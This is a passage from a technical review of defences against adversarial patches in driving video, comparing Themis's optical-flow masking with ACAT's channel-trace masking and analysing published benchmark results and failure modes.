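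This attack targets only the search. An attacker could target the vote with two patches, or place a decoy next to the patch, such as a harmless pattern of hard black and white edges. Themis sets its threshold at 75% of the strongest value in the image, so a decoy with a strong enough response could raise the threshold above the patch's values. Themis would then blank the decoy, which would not change the label, and treat the image as clean. Han and colleagues tested neither idea. They also ran the adaptive attack only on single ImageNet images, so it was not tested against a moving mask and could not target the optical flow.

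### Patches that attack optical flow

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, were the first to use patches against flow networks. They optimised each patch to reverse the direction of the estimated motion across the image. In some networks, a patch covering less than 1% of the image could disturb the flow in about half of it. A printed patch also worked in a real scene.

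Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, traced the problem to repeated patterns. Many flow networks estimate motion by matching small areas of one frame to small areas of the next. A patch of identical stripes produces many equally good matches. FlowNetC, the most vulnerable network, compares areas of only 31 by 31 pixels, which may contain nothing but stripes. RAFT's areas are 106 pixels wide and PWC-Net's are 631, so they usually include enough of the surroundings to identify the correct match. A striped disc made without any optimisation fooled FlowNetC. Giving the network larger areas and better training removed most of the weakness.

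The next table shows their results on KITTI, a set of real driving images. The error is the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true displacement. The patch measures 102 by 102 pixels, about 2% of the image, and is placed where it raises the error most.

| Flow network | Error with no patch | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 |
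| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 |

Ranjan and colleagues had found FlowNet2 highly vulnerable too, but Schrodi and colleagues discovered that the earlier tests had scaled its input images incorrectly. With the correct scaling, the optimised patch lost most of its effect.

Themis used SpyNet in some tests and DIS, a classical method without a neural network, in others. SpyNet is one of the more robust networks. Ranjan and colleagues did not test DIS, but the two classical methods they tested were hardly affected.

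These averages cover the whole image, but the image-based version of Themis depends on the flow at the patch. In the tests by Ranjan and colleagues, a patch of the same size raised SpyNet's average error by only 0.96 pixels. If all of that increase fell inside the patch, the error there would have risen by about 45 pixels. For PWC-Net, they observed that the damage did stay within the patch. SpyNet's result with another patch was more reassuring: its average error was slightly lower with the patch area included than without it (20.39 against 20.50). But that patch was optimised against two other networks to disturb the whole image, whereas an attacker who wanted to defeat Themis would only need to make the patch appear to stand still.

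In the stop-sign example, suppose Themis finds the patch in frame 40 and fits a mask exactly over it. If the estimated flow there is zero after that, the mask stays still while the patch moves towards the edge of the image. By frame 44 they no longer overlap, and five more frames pass before the next search in frame 50. Themis's real masks may be larger than the patch, which would delay the failure.

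*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this kind of attack. It used nine infrared lights fixed to a plastic plate that moved along a track. The lights varied from frame to frame to make the plate's motion disappear from the estimated flow. On a scale where 1 means no motion anywhere in the image, RAFT's output rose from about 0.83 to 0.92. The lights were no more than 1.2 metres from the camera, and the plate moved at 33 centimetres a second or less. The result shows that the flow estimate is vulnerable, but not that a printed patch could do the same, because a printed patch can't flicker.

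### Whether the failure of flow defences applies to Themis

Cleaning the frames with LGS or ILP before estimating the flow helped only FlowNetC in tests by Scheurer and colleagues, and much of that protection disappeared when the attacker knew the defence. LGS reduced the effect of an ordinary patch on FlowNetC from 73.7 pixels to 3.8, but a patch optimised with knowledge of LGS raised it to 23.4. With ILP, the effect was 4.7 pixels for an ordinary patch and 55.3 for one optimised with knowledge of ILP.

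For the better networks, the defence did most of the harm. Both methods remove dense detail, which is common in real streets and which flow networks need for matching. On clean images, LGS raised RAFT's error from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels. This version of RAFT was more accurate on KITTI than the one in the table. Scheurer and colleagues then tried a plain checkerboard patch. It changed RAFT's output by only 0.19 pixels without a defence, but by 1.45 pixels with LGS.

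Part of that change was an improvement. LGS measures detail relative to the sharpest detail in the image, so when a checkerboard is present, it filters the checkerboard and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The robustness score measures any difference between the outputs with and without the patch, so even better flow worsens the score. The loss of accuracy on clean images is the more reliable finding.

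None of this shows that Themis's own search fails. LGS and ILP look for sharp changes in brightness, whereas Themis uses first-layer values and then checks each candidate by rerunning the network. Scheurer and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to other defences based on sharp changes, but they leave open whether more specialised methods could protect optical flow. Themis applies its mask to protect the detector, and Han and colleagues describe no filtering of the frames used for optical flow. LGS would damage those frames only if someone added it to that step.

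The finding rules out LGS and ILP as easy ways to protect Themis's flow estimate. Scheurer and colleagues also argue that each component of a larger system needs its own test against an informed attacker, but Themis's flow estimate hasn't had one. Their scores can't substitute for that test because they exclude the patch area.

Ordinary flow errors may be a bigger problem for Themis on the road than attacks. SpyNet's average error on KITTI was 24 pixels without a patch, more than the full width of the stop-sign patch in frame 40. KITTI's frames are a tenth of a second apart, and Themis may have to carry a mask for three times as long. Han and colleagues also reduced the number of resolution levels in SpyNet to save time, and the coarse levels help such a network follow large movements. RAFT and PWC-Net are more accurate but can take longer to run. You and colleagues give PWC-Net's top speed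 as 35 frames a second on video of 1,024 by 436 pixels, or about 29 milliseconds per frame. On similar hardware, that would more than double the 23 milliseconds that Themis needs for an ordinary frame.

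## ACAT: carrying a mask from frame to frame and resetting it

ACAT (Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing) carries a description of the patch from frame to frame, whereas Themis carries a position and needs optical flow to keep it up to date. The description is a list of weights, one for each channel in an early layer of the network, that records which channels the patch activates most strongly. In each new frame, ACAT uses the weights to compute a fresh mask over the whole image. It starts a new search for a patch only when that mask becomes too small.

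Because ACAT ignores the patch's old position, it doesn't matter how far the patch has moved. In the stop-sign example, the patch moves so far between frames 59 and 60 that a mask left in place would miss most of it. ACAT can still find the patch in frame 60, as long as the patch activates the same channels as before.

### Why a patch stands out in certain channels

Rossolini and colleagues wanted to find the patch in an early layer, before its influence had spread. Simply adding up all the channels and applying a threshold didn't work, because harmless objects produce strong values there too. They argue that a patch works mainly through a subset of the channels, and that a set of weights $\sigma$, each between 0 and 1, can pick these out:

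$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(f^{\,l\to L}(\sigma\cdot h),\,y_{adv}\big)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(f^{\,l\to L}(h),\,y_{adv}\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the values in layer $l$, and $f^{\,l\to L}$ is the network after that layer. A lower attack loss means an output closer to the one the attacker wants. The weights can only turn channels down, yet the attack works at least as well with them, because the channels they turn down mostly carry the ordinary scene. The second part of the argument is that the same weights make the patch easier to separate from its surroundings, so a mask based on the weighted channels overlaps the true patch at least as well as one based on all channels.

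Both claims are trivially true if every weight is 1, so they matter only if a much more selective set of weights exists and a car can find it quickly. Only experiments can show whether both conditions hold.

Some earlier evidence comes from a different kind of attack, which makes faint changes across the whole image. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019), such an attack cut the accuracy of VGG-16, an image classifier, from 69% to 25%. Removing the attack's effect from the most susceptible half of a layer's channels restored at least 84% of the original accuracy. ACAT, however, relies on a patch's effect being concentrated in a smaller share of the channels.

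Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, his doctoral thesis, also offers a reason why patches over-activate a network at all. Take one pixel in a segmentation network, and let $h$ be its features in the last layer before classification. The patch changes them by $\hat h$. If $w$ is the difference between the weights of the attacker's class and those of the correct class, the attacker's class wins when

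$$w\cdot(h+\hat h)>0,\qquad\text{which requires}\qquad \lVert\hat h\rVert>\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert .$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the clean features pointed towards the correct class. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the clean features have length 10, the patch must change them by more than 8. Rossolini assumes that the change points almost exactly along $w$, which is the best case for the attacker because a change in any other direction would have to be larger.

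The weak point is $\alpha$. It is close to 1 for a pixel that the network classifies with confidence, but a pixel classified with less confidence might need only a small change. The calculation also concerns the last layer, whereas ACAT reads an early one. To connect them, Rossolini argues that because a pixel's influence fades with distance, a patch that affects distant parts of the image has to start with unusually strong values. This is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't show that the strong values will be concentrated in a few channels.

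### The trace, the heatmap and the threshold

Rossolini and colleagues call the list of weights the adversarial trace. In frame $t$, ACAT multiplies each channel by its weight and adds up the results at every position $p$, which gives a heatmap:

$$H^t_p=\sum_{c}\big(\sigma^t_c\big)^{\tau}\,h^t_{c,p}$$

Raising the weights to the power $\tau$ increases the contrast between strong and weak channels. With $\tau=2$, the value used in the tests, a channel with a weight of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one with a weight of 1. ACAT then smooths the heatmap with a small Gaussian filter to suppress isolated high values, and masks every position whose heat exceeds a threshold $\xi^t$.

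The new mask supplies the trace for the next frame. If $P^t$ is the set of masked positions, the weight of channel $c$ becomes

$$\sigma^{t+1}_c=N\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P^t}h^t_{c,p}\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{p\notin P^t}h^t_{c,p}\Big)$$

The function $N$ replaces negative differences with zero, then rescales the rest so that the lowest weight is 0 and the highest is 1. A channel gets a high weight if it is much stronger inside the mask than outside. Some channels are strong everywhere and don't help locate the patch, so subtracting the outside average keeps them from getting high weights. ACAT uses the rest of the current frame for this comparison, whereas Z-Mask uses averages from clean images.

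This calculation measures which channels the patch activates, but not which of them cause the attack's effect. That is enough to follow a patch, because ACAT can also use any harmless feature that makes the pattern easy to recognise, such as its colour.

A fixed threshold would not work, because the scale of the heatmap changes whenever the weights do. ACAT therefore sets a new one in every frame, based on the hottest part of the background:

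$$\xi^{t+1}=\max_{p\in B^t}H^t_p+\Big(Q_{70}\big(H^t_{B}\big)-\operatorname{mean}\big(H^t_{B}\big)\Big)$$

The background $B^t$ is every position outside a slightly enlarged version of the mask. Enlarging the mask keeps the blurred edge of the patch out of the background. $Q_{70}$ is the 70th percentile over the background positions.

The notation in the paper and the thesis can also be read as taking the maximum over the patch rather than the background. Taking it over the background is an inference from the rule's purpose, which is to reduce false positives. Taking it over the patch would put the threshold near or above the patch's hottest value, so ACAT would mask almost nothing in the next frame.

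The term in brackets is meant as a safety margin. For a bell-shaped distribution, it adds about half a standard deviation. But it can be negative when a few background positions are much hotter than the rest. For example, if 80% of the background has a heat of 1 and 20% has a heat of 6, the mean is 2 and $Q_{70}$ is 1. The threshold is then $6+1-2=5$, and if the next frame looked the same, ACAT would mask the hotter 20% of the background.

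### A worked example with four channels

Real layers have many more channels, but four are enough to show the update. These values are invented.

| Channel | Mean inside the mask | Mean outside | Difference | Weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

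Channel 4 is fairly strong inside the patch, but much stronger elsewhere, so it gets no weight.

Now consider a brightly lit shop window with values of 2, 2, 4 and 9 in the four channels. Added up without weights, they come to 17, compared with 13.5 for a typical position in the patch. A plain threshold low enough to catch the patch would therefore mask the shop window first. With the new weights, the patch has a heat of

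$$1\times5+0.25\times3+0.01\times2.5+0\times3\approx5.78,$$

and the shop window has a heat of only 2.54.

If the shop window is the hottest thing in the background, the maximum background heat is 2.54. The average is 1.27. If $Q_{70}$ is 1.40, the margin is 0.13 and the threshold for the next frame is 2.67. ACAT would still mask the patch if it lost half its heat.

The example applies the new weights to the current frame when it sets the threshold. ACAT must do this on the first attacked frame because it has no earlier trace.

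### One frame at a time

At the start of a drive, ACAT has no trace, so it runs Z-Mask on every frame. This takes only one inference pass on a clean frame.

Suppose Z-Mask first finds the patch in frame 40 of the stop-sign example. ACAT calculates the trace and the threshold from values that Z-Mask's pass already produced. The network then runs again on the masked image, so the frame takes two passes, as it would with Z-Mask alone.

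In frame 41, the trace exists and Z-Mask doesn't run. The network processes the frame up to the chosen layer and pauses while ACAT computes the heatmap and the mask. If the mask is large enough, ACAT updates the trace and the threshold, sets the masked feature positions to zero, and resumes the network from that layer. The processing before and after the pause makes up one pass through the network.

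Blanking features instead of pixels works only because the layer is early enough that the patch's influence has not yet spread. For DDRNet, a fast segmentation network, Rossolini and colleagues chose a layer with a 128 by 256 grid for images of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. Each grid position corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels, which is fine enough to outline a patch of reasonable size.

ACAT continues this way until the mask covers fewer than $\lambda_M$ positions, a minimum the user sets. It then deletes the trace, and Z-Mask takes over again from the next frame. Rossolini and colleagues chose size as the test because larger patches tend to do more harm, and suggest that a small mask could mean the patch is too small or too far away to matter.

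This reset can start a new search sooner than Themis's schedule would. If a lorry passes in front of the patch, the mask disappears and ACAT resets at once, so Z-Mask is already searching when the patch comes back into view. Themis might take up to nine frames to search again.

However, when the mask is too small, ACAT resets by deleting the trace and passes that frame's unmasked features to the remaining layers. This is harmless if the patch has gone, but if the patch is still there and ACAT has lost track of it, the patch can take effect for one frame.

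A small patch can cause this repeatedly, because Z-Mask's first mask doesn't have to pass the size test. In the stop-sign example, the patch is 20 pixels wide in frame 40 and covers about six positions on DDRNet's grid. If $\lambda_M$ is 20 positions, the mask is too small until frame 54, when the patch is 37.5 pixels wide. Even if Z-Mask found the patch every time it ran, ACAT would mask it in frame 40, reset in frame 41, mask it in frame 42, and so on, leaving half of the 14 frames from 40 to 53 without a mask. A lower $\lambda_M$ would prevent this, but it would also let a few stray hot positions keep a useless trace from being reset.

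An attacker with a screen might produce the same pattern on purpose by switching between two patches that drive different channels. Each switch could make the mask vanish, and the new patch would then have one frame to affect the model.

ACAT could close the gap without increasing the total number of passes. The network already runs to the end on a reset frame, so Z-Mask could search the values from that pass. If Z-Mask found a patch, the network would run again on the masked image. The reset frame would then take two passes instead of one, and the next frame would take one instead of two.

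### How many passes ACAT saves

Take a sequence of $N$ frames that all contain a patch, and let $R$ be the number of times Z-Mask initialises ACAT, including the first. Each initialisation takes two passes and every other frame takes one, so the total is

$$2R+(N-R)=N+R .$$

A defence that needs two passes on every attacked frame takes $2N$. The formula assumes that Z-Mask finds the patch whenever it runs, that all passes take equally long, and that computing heatmaps and masks takes no time.

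Rossolini and colleagues tested ACAT on simulated scenes of 50 images each. Using masks from Z-Mask, they counted 1 to 33 initialisations per scene. The maximum was 21 for BiseNet and 33 for DDRNet.

| Initialisations in 50 frames | Passes with ACAT | Passes with a two-pass defence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 100 | 49% |
| 21 | 71 | 100 | 29% |
| 33 | 83 | 100 | 17% |

With one initialisation, ACAT saves nearly half of the computation. The other two rows are harder to compare with Z-Mask, because the published algorithm leaves reset frames unmasked. Every initialisation after the first must follow a reset, so 21 initialisations mean at least 20 frames without a mask. ACAT would use 71 passes to mask at most 30 frames, or at least about 2.4 passes per masked frame. Z-Mask alone would mask all 50 frames at two passes each. In a sequence of 50 frames, ACAT uses fewer passes per masked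 frame only if it needs no more than 17 initialisations.

The published algorithm can't produce 33 initialisations in 50 frames, because it can initialise on every second frame at most, or 25 times. In his thesis, Rossolini describes the same counts as resets, but resets have the same limit. The tests may have reinitialised ACAT on the same image after a reset, as in the change suggested above. In that case, no frame would go unmasked, and the total would still be 83 passes if the software reused the results from the early layers.

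ACAT lowers the average load but not the peak, because the first attacked frame always takes two passes. The car's computer therefore still needs enough time for two passes between frames, or a way to handle an occasional late result. During a long attack, though, most frames leave time for other work.

### Wrong masks that are large enough

ACAT resets the mask only when it is too small. It does not limit how large the mask can grow or check that the mask still covers a patch. The failures described below follow from the algorithm as written, and Rossolini and colleagues did not measure how often they occur.

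The simplest one begins when Z-Mask mistakes a pedestrian for a patch in the first mask. ACAT then learns the channels that distinguish the pedestrian from the background, and may follow the pedestrian from frame to frame. The mistake could last until the pedestrian is too small or has left the view.

A correct trace can also shift to a harmless object later. Suppose the car passes the stop sign in the worked example, and a van with a striped side appears just as the patch leaves the view. The van's values in the four channels are 3, 1, 3 and 5, which give it a heat of 3.28. This is above the threshold of 2.67, so ACAT masks the van. The next trace comes from the van, whose heat rises to 3.61, while the shop window's is 2.81. With a margin similar to the earlier one, the van stays masked, and the car may fail to detect it for as long as it is in view.

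Z-Mask uses the deep layers to reject harmless objects, which gives it some protection against masking them. ACAT skips this check while it is tracing a patch, because waiting for the deep layers would require a second pass. This makes ACAT faster than Z-Mask but more likely to keep masking a harmless object.

### Learning from its own mistakes

ACAT trains each new trace on its own latest mask, so an error in one frame can cause a larger error in the next. Suppose Z-Mask's first mask covers the patch and an equal area of the stop sign around it. The sign's surface has values of 2, 1, 6 and 2 in the four channels. The table shows what happens if the rest of the scene stays the same. The shop window is the hottest part of the background, so the threshold is a little above its heat.

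| Region | Heat if ACAT learned from the patch alone | Heat in the first frame after the bad mask | Heat in the second frame after the bad mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.78 | 7.33 | 3.51 |
| Surface of the sign | 2.31 | 6.60 | 6.40 |
| Shop window | 2.54 | 5.28 | 4.41 |

With a correct trace, ACAT masks the patch and leaves the sign visible, but after the bad first mask it masks the whole sign. The patch makes up only 16% of that area, so the next trace mainly describes the sign. One frame later, the patch is cooler than the shop window, and ACAT masks the stop sign but not the patch. This mask is more than large enough to prevent a reset.

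These values were chosen to produce drift, and with others the mask might return to the patch. But the problem is well known in video tracking. SAM 2, a general-purpose model that follows objects through video, stores its earlier masks and uses them to find the object in later frames. *SAM2Long* (2024) describes how a wrong mask in this memory can't be corrected and leads to errors in later frames. *SAM2Dual* (2026) calls the build-up of errors a central challenge in long videos and shows SAM 2 gradually losing its target in a sequence of more than 1,300 frames.

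ACAT updates its trace whenever the mask is large enough, regardless of how reliable the mask is. Newer trackers are more selective. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) reports that SAM 3 stores only frames in which the target is confidently detected, and that SAM2Long follows several possible masks at once in case the most likely one is wrong.

Unlike these trackers, ACAT has no long-term memory. Each trace comes entirely from the latest frame, so an old error doesn't linger if the mask becomes accurate again, but nothing ties the trace to the original patch. ACAT could keep the first trace, compare later ones with it, and reset if they became too different. Because a patch can drive different channels as it gets closer, this test would need to allow some change.

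The reset is better at catching a mask that covers too little of the patch than one that covers too much. If a large part of the patch lies outside the mask and its enlarged border, ACAT treats that part as background. The threshold then rises to the heat of the patch, so very little exceeds it in the next frame and ACAT resets. This may explain why Rossolini and colleagues found that frequent resets came mainly from inaccurate Z-Mask masks. A mask that covers too much doesn't raise the threshold in this way, so ACAT can keep using it.

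### A second patch in other channels

While ACAT is following one patch, Z-Mask does not search for others. Whether ACAT masks a second patch depends on which channels that patch activates. If it activates the same channels as the first, its heat will be high enough for ACAT to mask both. But in the worked example, a second patch with values of 1.5, 1, 2 and 12 has a heat of only 1.77, below the threshold of 2.67, so ACAT does not mask it, even though its value in channel 4 is the highest in the scene.

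The trace update makes this worse because the second patch is outside the mask, so its strong values raise the background average for channel 4 and help keep that channel's weight at zero. ACAT would continue to ignore the second patch as long as the first kept the mask above the minimum size.

An attacker could exploit this with a decoy. While ACAT tracked a large patch on a billboard, a smaller patch on a stop sign, optimised to activate other channels, would carry out the attack. The attacker would need to know or guess which channels the decoy activates. The decoy would also have to come into view first, because Z-Mask might otherwise find both patches.

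Even then, a single trace has to represent two different patterns. If the first mask covers equal areas of the two patches in the example, the trace is based on their average. The patches then have heats of 6.73 and 6.62, compared with 6.05 for the shop window. When ACAT followed only the first patch, that patch was more than twice as hot as the shop window. Now it is only 11% hotter, so a safety margin of 0.7 would leave both patches unmasked. Keeping a separate trace for each patch would avoid this and would need only a few extra calculations in the early layer.

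*SpaNN* (2025) is a single-frame defence designed to detect several patches at once. It also examines an early layer, but it applies a series of thresholds and looks at how the clusters of strong values change from one to the next. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of patches. Replacing Z-Mask with a method like this could improve ACAT's first mask, but it wouldn't help with a patch that appeared later, because ACAT runs the single-frame defence only when it has no trace.

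The thesis gives the same ACAT algorithm and reset rule, with no changes to address these problems. Its suggestions for further work concern other matters, such as whether patches also over-activate transformer networks.

A regular search, like the one in Themis, would limit all of these errors. If Z-Mask ran on every tenth frame as well as after each reset, a sequence of 50 attacked frames with no other resets would need five initialisations instead of one. The total would rise from 51 passes to 55, still 45% fewer than a two-pass defence needs. At 20 frames a second, a wrong mask or an unnoticed second patch would last at most half a second, unless Z-Mask repeated the error.

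## How ACAT performed in simulated and real driving footage

Rossolini and colleagues found no existing video benchmark for a defence like ACAT, so they built two tests. One used simulated street scenes with every pixel labelled by its correct class. The labels let them measure how well ACAT restored the segmentation, but the images were not in sequence. The other test used consecutive frames of real driving video with a patch pasted in. These frames had no labels, so the researchers could measure only how well the mask covered the patch. Neither test measures how well the complete system protects a network's output over a stretch of video. Mask accuracy can't substitute for that measurement, because Zheng and colleagues found it to be a poor guide to protection.

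### Nine scenes with adversarial billboards

The simulated images came from CARLA-GeAR, a tool that builds test sets in the CARLA driving simulator. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues explain in *CARLA-GEAR* that the tool puts the camera car at a random position near a billboard, adds random cars and pedestrians, saves an image with its labels, then clears the street and repeats. For each billboard, the team collected 100 images without a patch and used them to optimise a patch against one network. They then loaded the patch into the simulator, which drew it with the same light and perspective as everything else. The test images with and without the patch use the same random seed, so they differ only in the patch.

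The ACAT test used nine such scenes of 50 images each, with separate patches for BiseNet and DDRNet. The viewpoints are random, so a defence cannot track the patch between images. Rossolini and colleagues switched off the updates for this reason, and ACAT kept the trace and threshold from its starting image until a reset. The test shows whether channel weights learned from one view can be used to find the patch in others. This is harder than video in one respect, because the distance and angle can change completely between images. But the patches are 7.4 metres wide, about 25 times as wide as the one in the stop-sign example, and every scene is set at noon in clear weather.

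Rossolini and colleagues ran ACAT with starting masks from Z-Mask, as a car would have to, and also with the true outline of the patch. They averaged the results over five random orderings of the images. The table gives mIoU as a percentage, so 28.35 is 0.2835 on the scale used earlier. Losses are in percentage points, with the number of initialisations in brackets.

| Network and scene | mIoU with no patch | Loss with no defence | Loss with Z-Mask | Loss with ACAT, started by Z-Mask | Loss with ACAT, started from the true mask |
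|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiseNet, scene 1 | 28.35 | 10.20 | 5.32 | 2.90 (2) | 2.90 (1) |
| BiseNet, scene 7 | 20.56 | 7.00 | 4.84 | 2.89 (21) | 2.87 (1) |
| BiseNet, scene 8 | 24.46 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 5.92 (1) | 0.63 (1) |
| BiseNet, scene 9 | 23.68 | 6.75 | 5.89 | 5.12 (1) | 0.78 (1) |
| DDRNet, scene 4 | 34.22 | 6.53 | 5.20 | 3.52 (6) | 3.29 (1) |
| DDRNet, scene 7 | 30.73 | 12.69 | 3.58 | 4.25 (33) | 1.52 (1) |
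| BiseNet, average of all nine | 25.77 | 6.11 | 3.87 | 3.63 | 1.96 |
| DDRNet, average of all nine | 33.34 | 3.15 | 2.68 | 1.70 | 0.73 |

For BiseNet in scene 1, ACAT cut the loss from 10.2 points to 2.9, using a trace from only one or two of the 50 images. This is the best evidence that a patch keeps activating the same channels when the camera films it from different positions.

When ACAT started from the true mask, it beat Z-Mask in 17 of the 18 tests. When it started from Z-Mask's mask, which is the version a car could use, it beat Z-Mask in 12, tied in one and did worse in five. Rossolini and colleagues' claim that ACAT consistently outperforms the other methods is therefore nearly true of the first version but not of the second. On average, ACAT recovered 68% of what BiseNet lost and 77% of what DDRNet lost when it started from the true mask, but only 41% and 46% when it started from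 Z-Mask's.

Differences of a point or two in these scores could be noise. BiseNet's mIoU is 68.7% on Cityscapes but between 20.6% and 29.7% in these scenes. Nesti and colleagues point out that simulated streets look different from the real ones the networks were trained on, that the simulator's labels are often too fine-grained, and that standard scores don't fully reflect how well an attack or defence works. Even without a defence, the patch lowered DDRNet's score by less than 2.5 points in six of nine scenes, and in scene 1 the score rose by 0.65. It rose by 1.59 with ACAT started from the true mask, though blanking out part of a billboard shouldn't make a street easier to segment than it was with no patch.

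### What a bad starting mask does

The result for BiseNet's scene 8 is too large to dismiss in this way. ACAT lost 5.92 points when it started from Z-Mask's masks, twice as many as the network lost with no defence, but 0.63 when it started from the true mask. Both runs used the same images, network and rule for computing weights. The trace also couldn't have drifted from the patch to something else, because updates were switched off. The fault must therefore lie in the masks that Z-Mask supplied, as Rossolini and colleagues also conclude.

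ACAT took a mask from Z-Mask once in this scene (an initialisation count of 1) and never reset, although it was doing more harm than good. Most likely, the trace described some ordinary part of the street, and ACAT blanked that part out in image after image. The reset rule checks only whether the mask is too small, and this one was evidently large enough.

Scene 9 follows the same pattern, with a loss of 5.12 points instead of 0.78 and again only one initialisation. Rossolini gives a clue to the cause in his thesis, which also reports how Z-Mask affected BiseNet when the billboards carried no patch. It cost the network 4.76 points in scene 9 and 1.02 in scene 8, its two worst results in the nine scenes. Z-Mask seems to mistake something harmless for a patch there. It did so even though Rossolini had fitted its thresholds partly on other images of these same billboards. (BiseNet's scores with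 Z-Mask in the thesis match those in the ACAT test exactly, so both probably used the same version.)

Running Z-Mask on every image of scene 8 did not help, but it was only slightly worse than no defence, losing 3.00 points. ACAT did worse because it repeated one bad choice throughout the scene, while Z-Mask made a new choice for each image.

ACAT still limited the loss in scenes where it needed many initialisations. In BiseNet's scene 7, it needed 21 and lost only 2.89 points, almost exactly what it lost when it started from the true mask. In DDRNet's scene 7, it needed 33 and cut the loss from 12.69 points to 4.25. The loss there was slightly smaller with Z-Mask alone, at 3.58, and much smaller when ACAT started from the true mask, at 1.52. Rossolini and colleagues attribute the frequent resets to inaccurate masks from Z-Mask. Over all 18 tests, ACAT needed 134 initialisations with Z-Mask's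 masks and 21 with true ones, which supports this explanation.

The count therefore measures computing load but is a poor measure of safety, since each reset at least gives Z-Mask another chance. The counts alone would mislead an engineer into worrying about scene 7 and trusting scene 8.

The quality of the starting mask also depends on how Z-Mask is tuned. In another table in Rossolini's thesis, DDRNet lost 12.69 points in scene 7 with Z-Mask, the same as with no defence, compared with 3.58 in the ACAT test. Yet Z-Mask's alarm score perfectly separated the attacked images of that scene from the clean ones. The alarm threshold may have been too high for that scene, so the over-activation Z-Mask measured didn't trigger the defence.

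### A patch that slides across real streets

For the video test, Rossolini and colleagues took three Cityscapes sequences with frames of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and pasted a patch into every frame. In frame $k$, its position and scale were

$$x_k=c_x+500\sin(0.05k+\omega_x)$$

$$y_k=c_y+300\sin(0.05k+\omega_y)$$

$$s_k=1+0.3\sin(0.05k+\omega_s)$$

Here $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the coordinates of the image's centre, and the $\omega$ values set where in its cycle the patch starts. The horizontal speed is the rate at which $x_k$ changes:

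$$\frac{dx_k}{dk}=500\times0.05\cos(0.05k+\omega_x)=25\cos(0.05k+\omega_x)$$

The patch therefore moves sideways by at most 25 pixels a frame, or 1.2% of the image's width. According to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, the Cityscapes cameras recorded 17 frames a second, so the patch's top speed is about 425 pixels a second. The patch takes 126 frames, or 7.4 seconds, to move from one side to the other and back.

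This motion is small for a large patch. If a patch 300 pixels wide moves 25 pixels sideways between frames, the previous frame's mask still has an IoU of 0.85 with the patch. In the stop-sign example, the mask from frame 59 has an IoU of only 0.11 with the patch in frame 60.

Changes in the patch's appearance are harder for ACAT than speed. But the scale in these videos stays between 0.7 and 1.3, so the patch never doubles in size, whereas the patch on the stop sign grows from 9 to 60 pixels wide during the approach. The pasted patch also always faces the camera and, like the patch in Mu's videos, drifts around the image regardless of how the car is moving.

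### Patches with weakened activation

Because printed patches cause less over-activation than digital ones, Rossolini and colleagues optimised their patches to fool the network while holding down the activation:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{OZ}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the usual attack loss. $\mathcal{L}_{OZ}$ measures how far the Z-scores inside the patch are from zero, averaged over the channels of the chosen layers. With $\beta=1$, $\mathcal{L}_{OZ}$ has no effect and the result is an ordinary patch. A lower $\beta$ makes the patch harder to detect but less damaging. The video test used $\beta=0.6$ and $0.8$.

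The table shows the Mask-IoU for each patch. The last row is ACAT with no channel weights, no updates and no noise filter.

| Defence | BiseNet, β = 0.6 | BiseNet, β = 0.8 | DDRNet, β = 0.6 | DDRNet, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Mask | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ACAT, started from the true mask | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ACAT without weights, updates or filter | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

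ACAT had an advantage over Z-Mask in this comparison because it started from the true mask. It still scored higher than Z-Mask when it started from Z-Mask's own masks, though Rossolini and colleagues show those scores only as curves in a chart. ACAT can improve on its starting mask because it uses the mask to compute channel weights rather than copying its outline. Errors could build up from frame to frame, but that doesn't seem to have happened often with one large patch and a reasonable starting mask.

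Rossolini and colleagues also tried updating the trace and threshold only once every several frames. To their surprise, ACAT still worked well and outperformed Z-Mask. They think this is partly because the videos are rather static, so the patch kept activating a similar set of channels. They expect ACAT to need more frequent updates when the background and the patch's appearance change faster. If infrequent updates were also enough on the road, ACAT could learn only from masks that there was some reason to trust.

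### Which parts of ACAT do the work

The zeros for DDRNet in the table show how much ACAT depends on its channel weights. Without them, some harmless part of the street has higher heatmap values than the patch, which raises the threshold above the patch's values. With the complete method, DDRNet's Mask-IoU rises from nearly zero to 0.86. For these patches and these two networks, ACAT can therefore use a mask to compute weights that single out the patch.

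ACAT needs fewer of its four parts to work well on BiseNet than on DDRNet. The parts are the average inside the mask, the subtraction of the average outside it, the updates and the filter. When Rossolini and colleagues switched on just one part, BiseNet's score rose to 0.89, but DDRNet's reached only 0.07 for one patch and 0.01 for the other. With two parts, DDRNet reached 0.77 and 0.85. They conclude that the average inside the mask matters most and that subtracting the outside average refines the result.

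The choice of layer also affected how accurately ACAT located the patches. On DDRNet, its Mask-IoU was 0.86 for both patches in layer 2, the early layer used in the other tests. It fell to 0.72 and 0.61 in layer 3, which has half as many positions in each direction, and to 0.52 and 0.50 in layer 5, which has a grid of 32 by 64. Rossolini and colleagues found that the masks from deeper layers spread beyond the edges of the patch.

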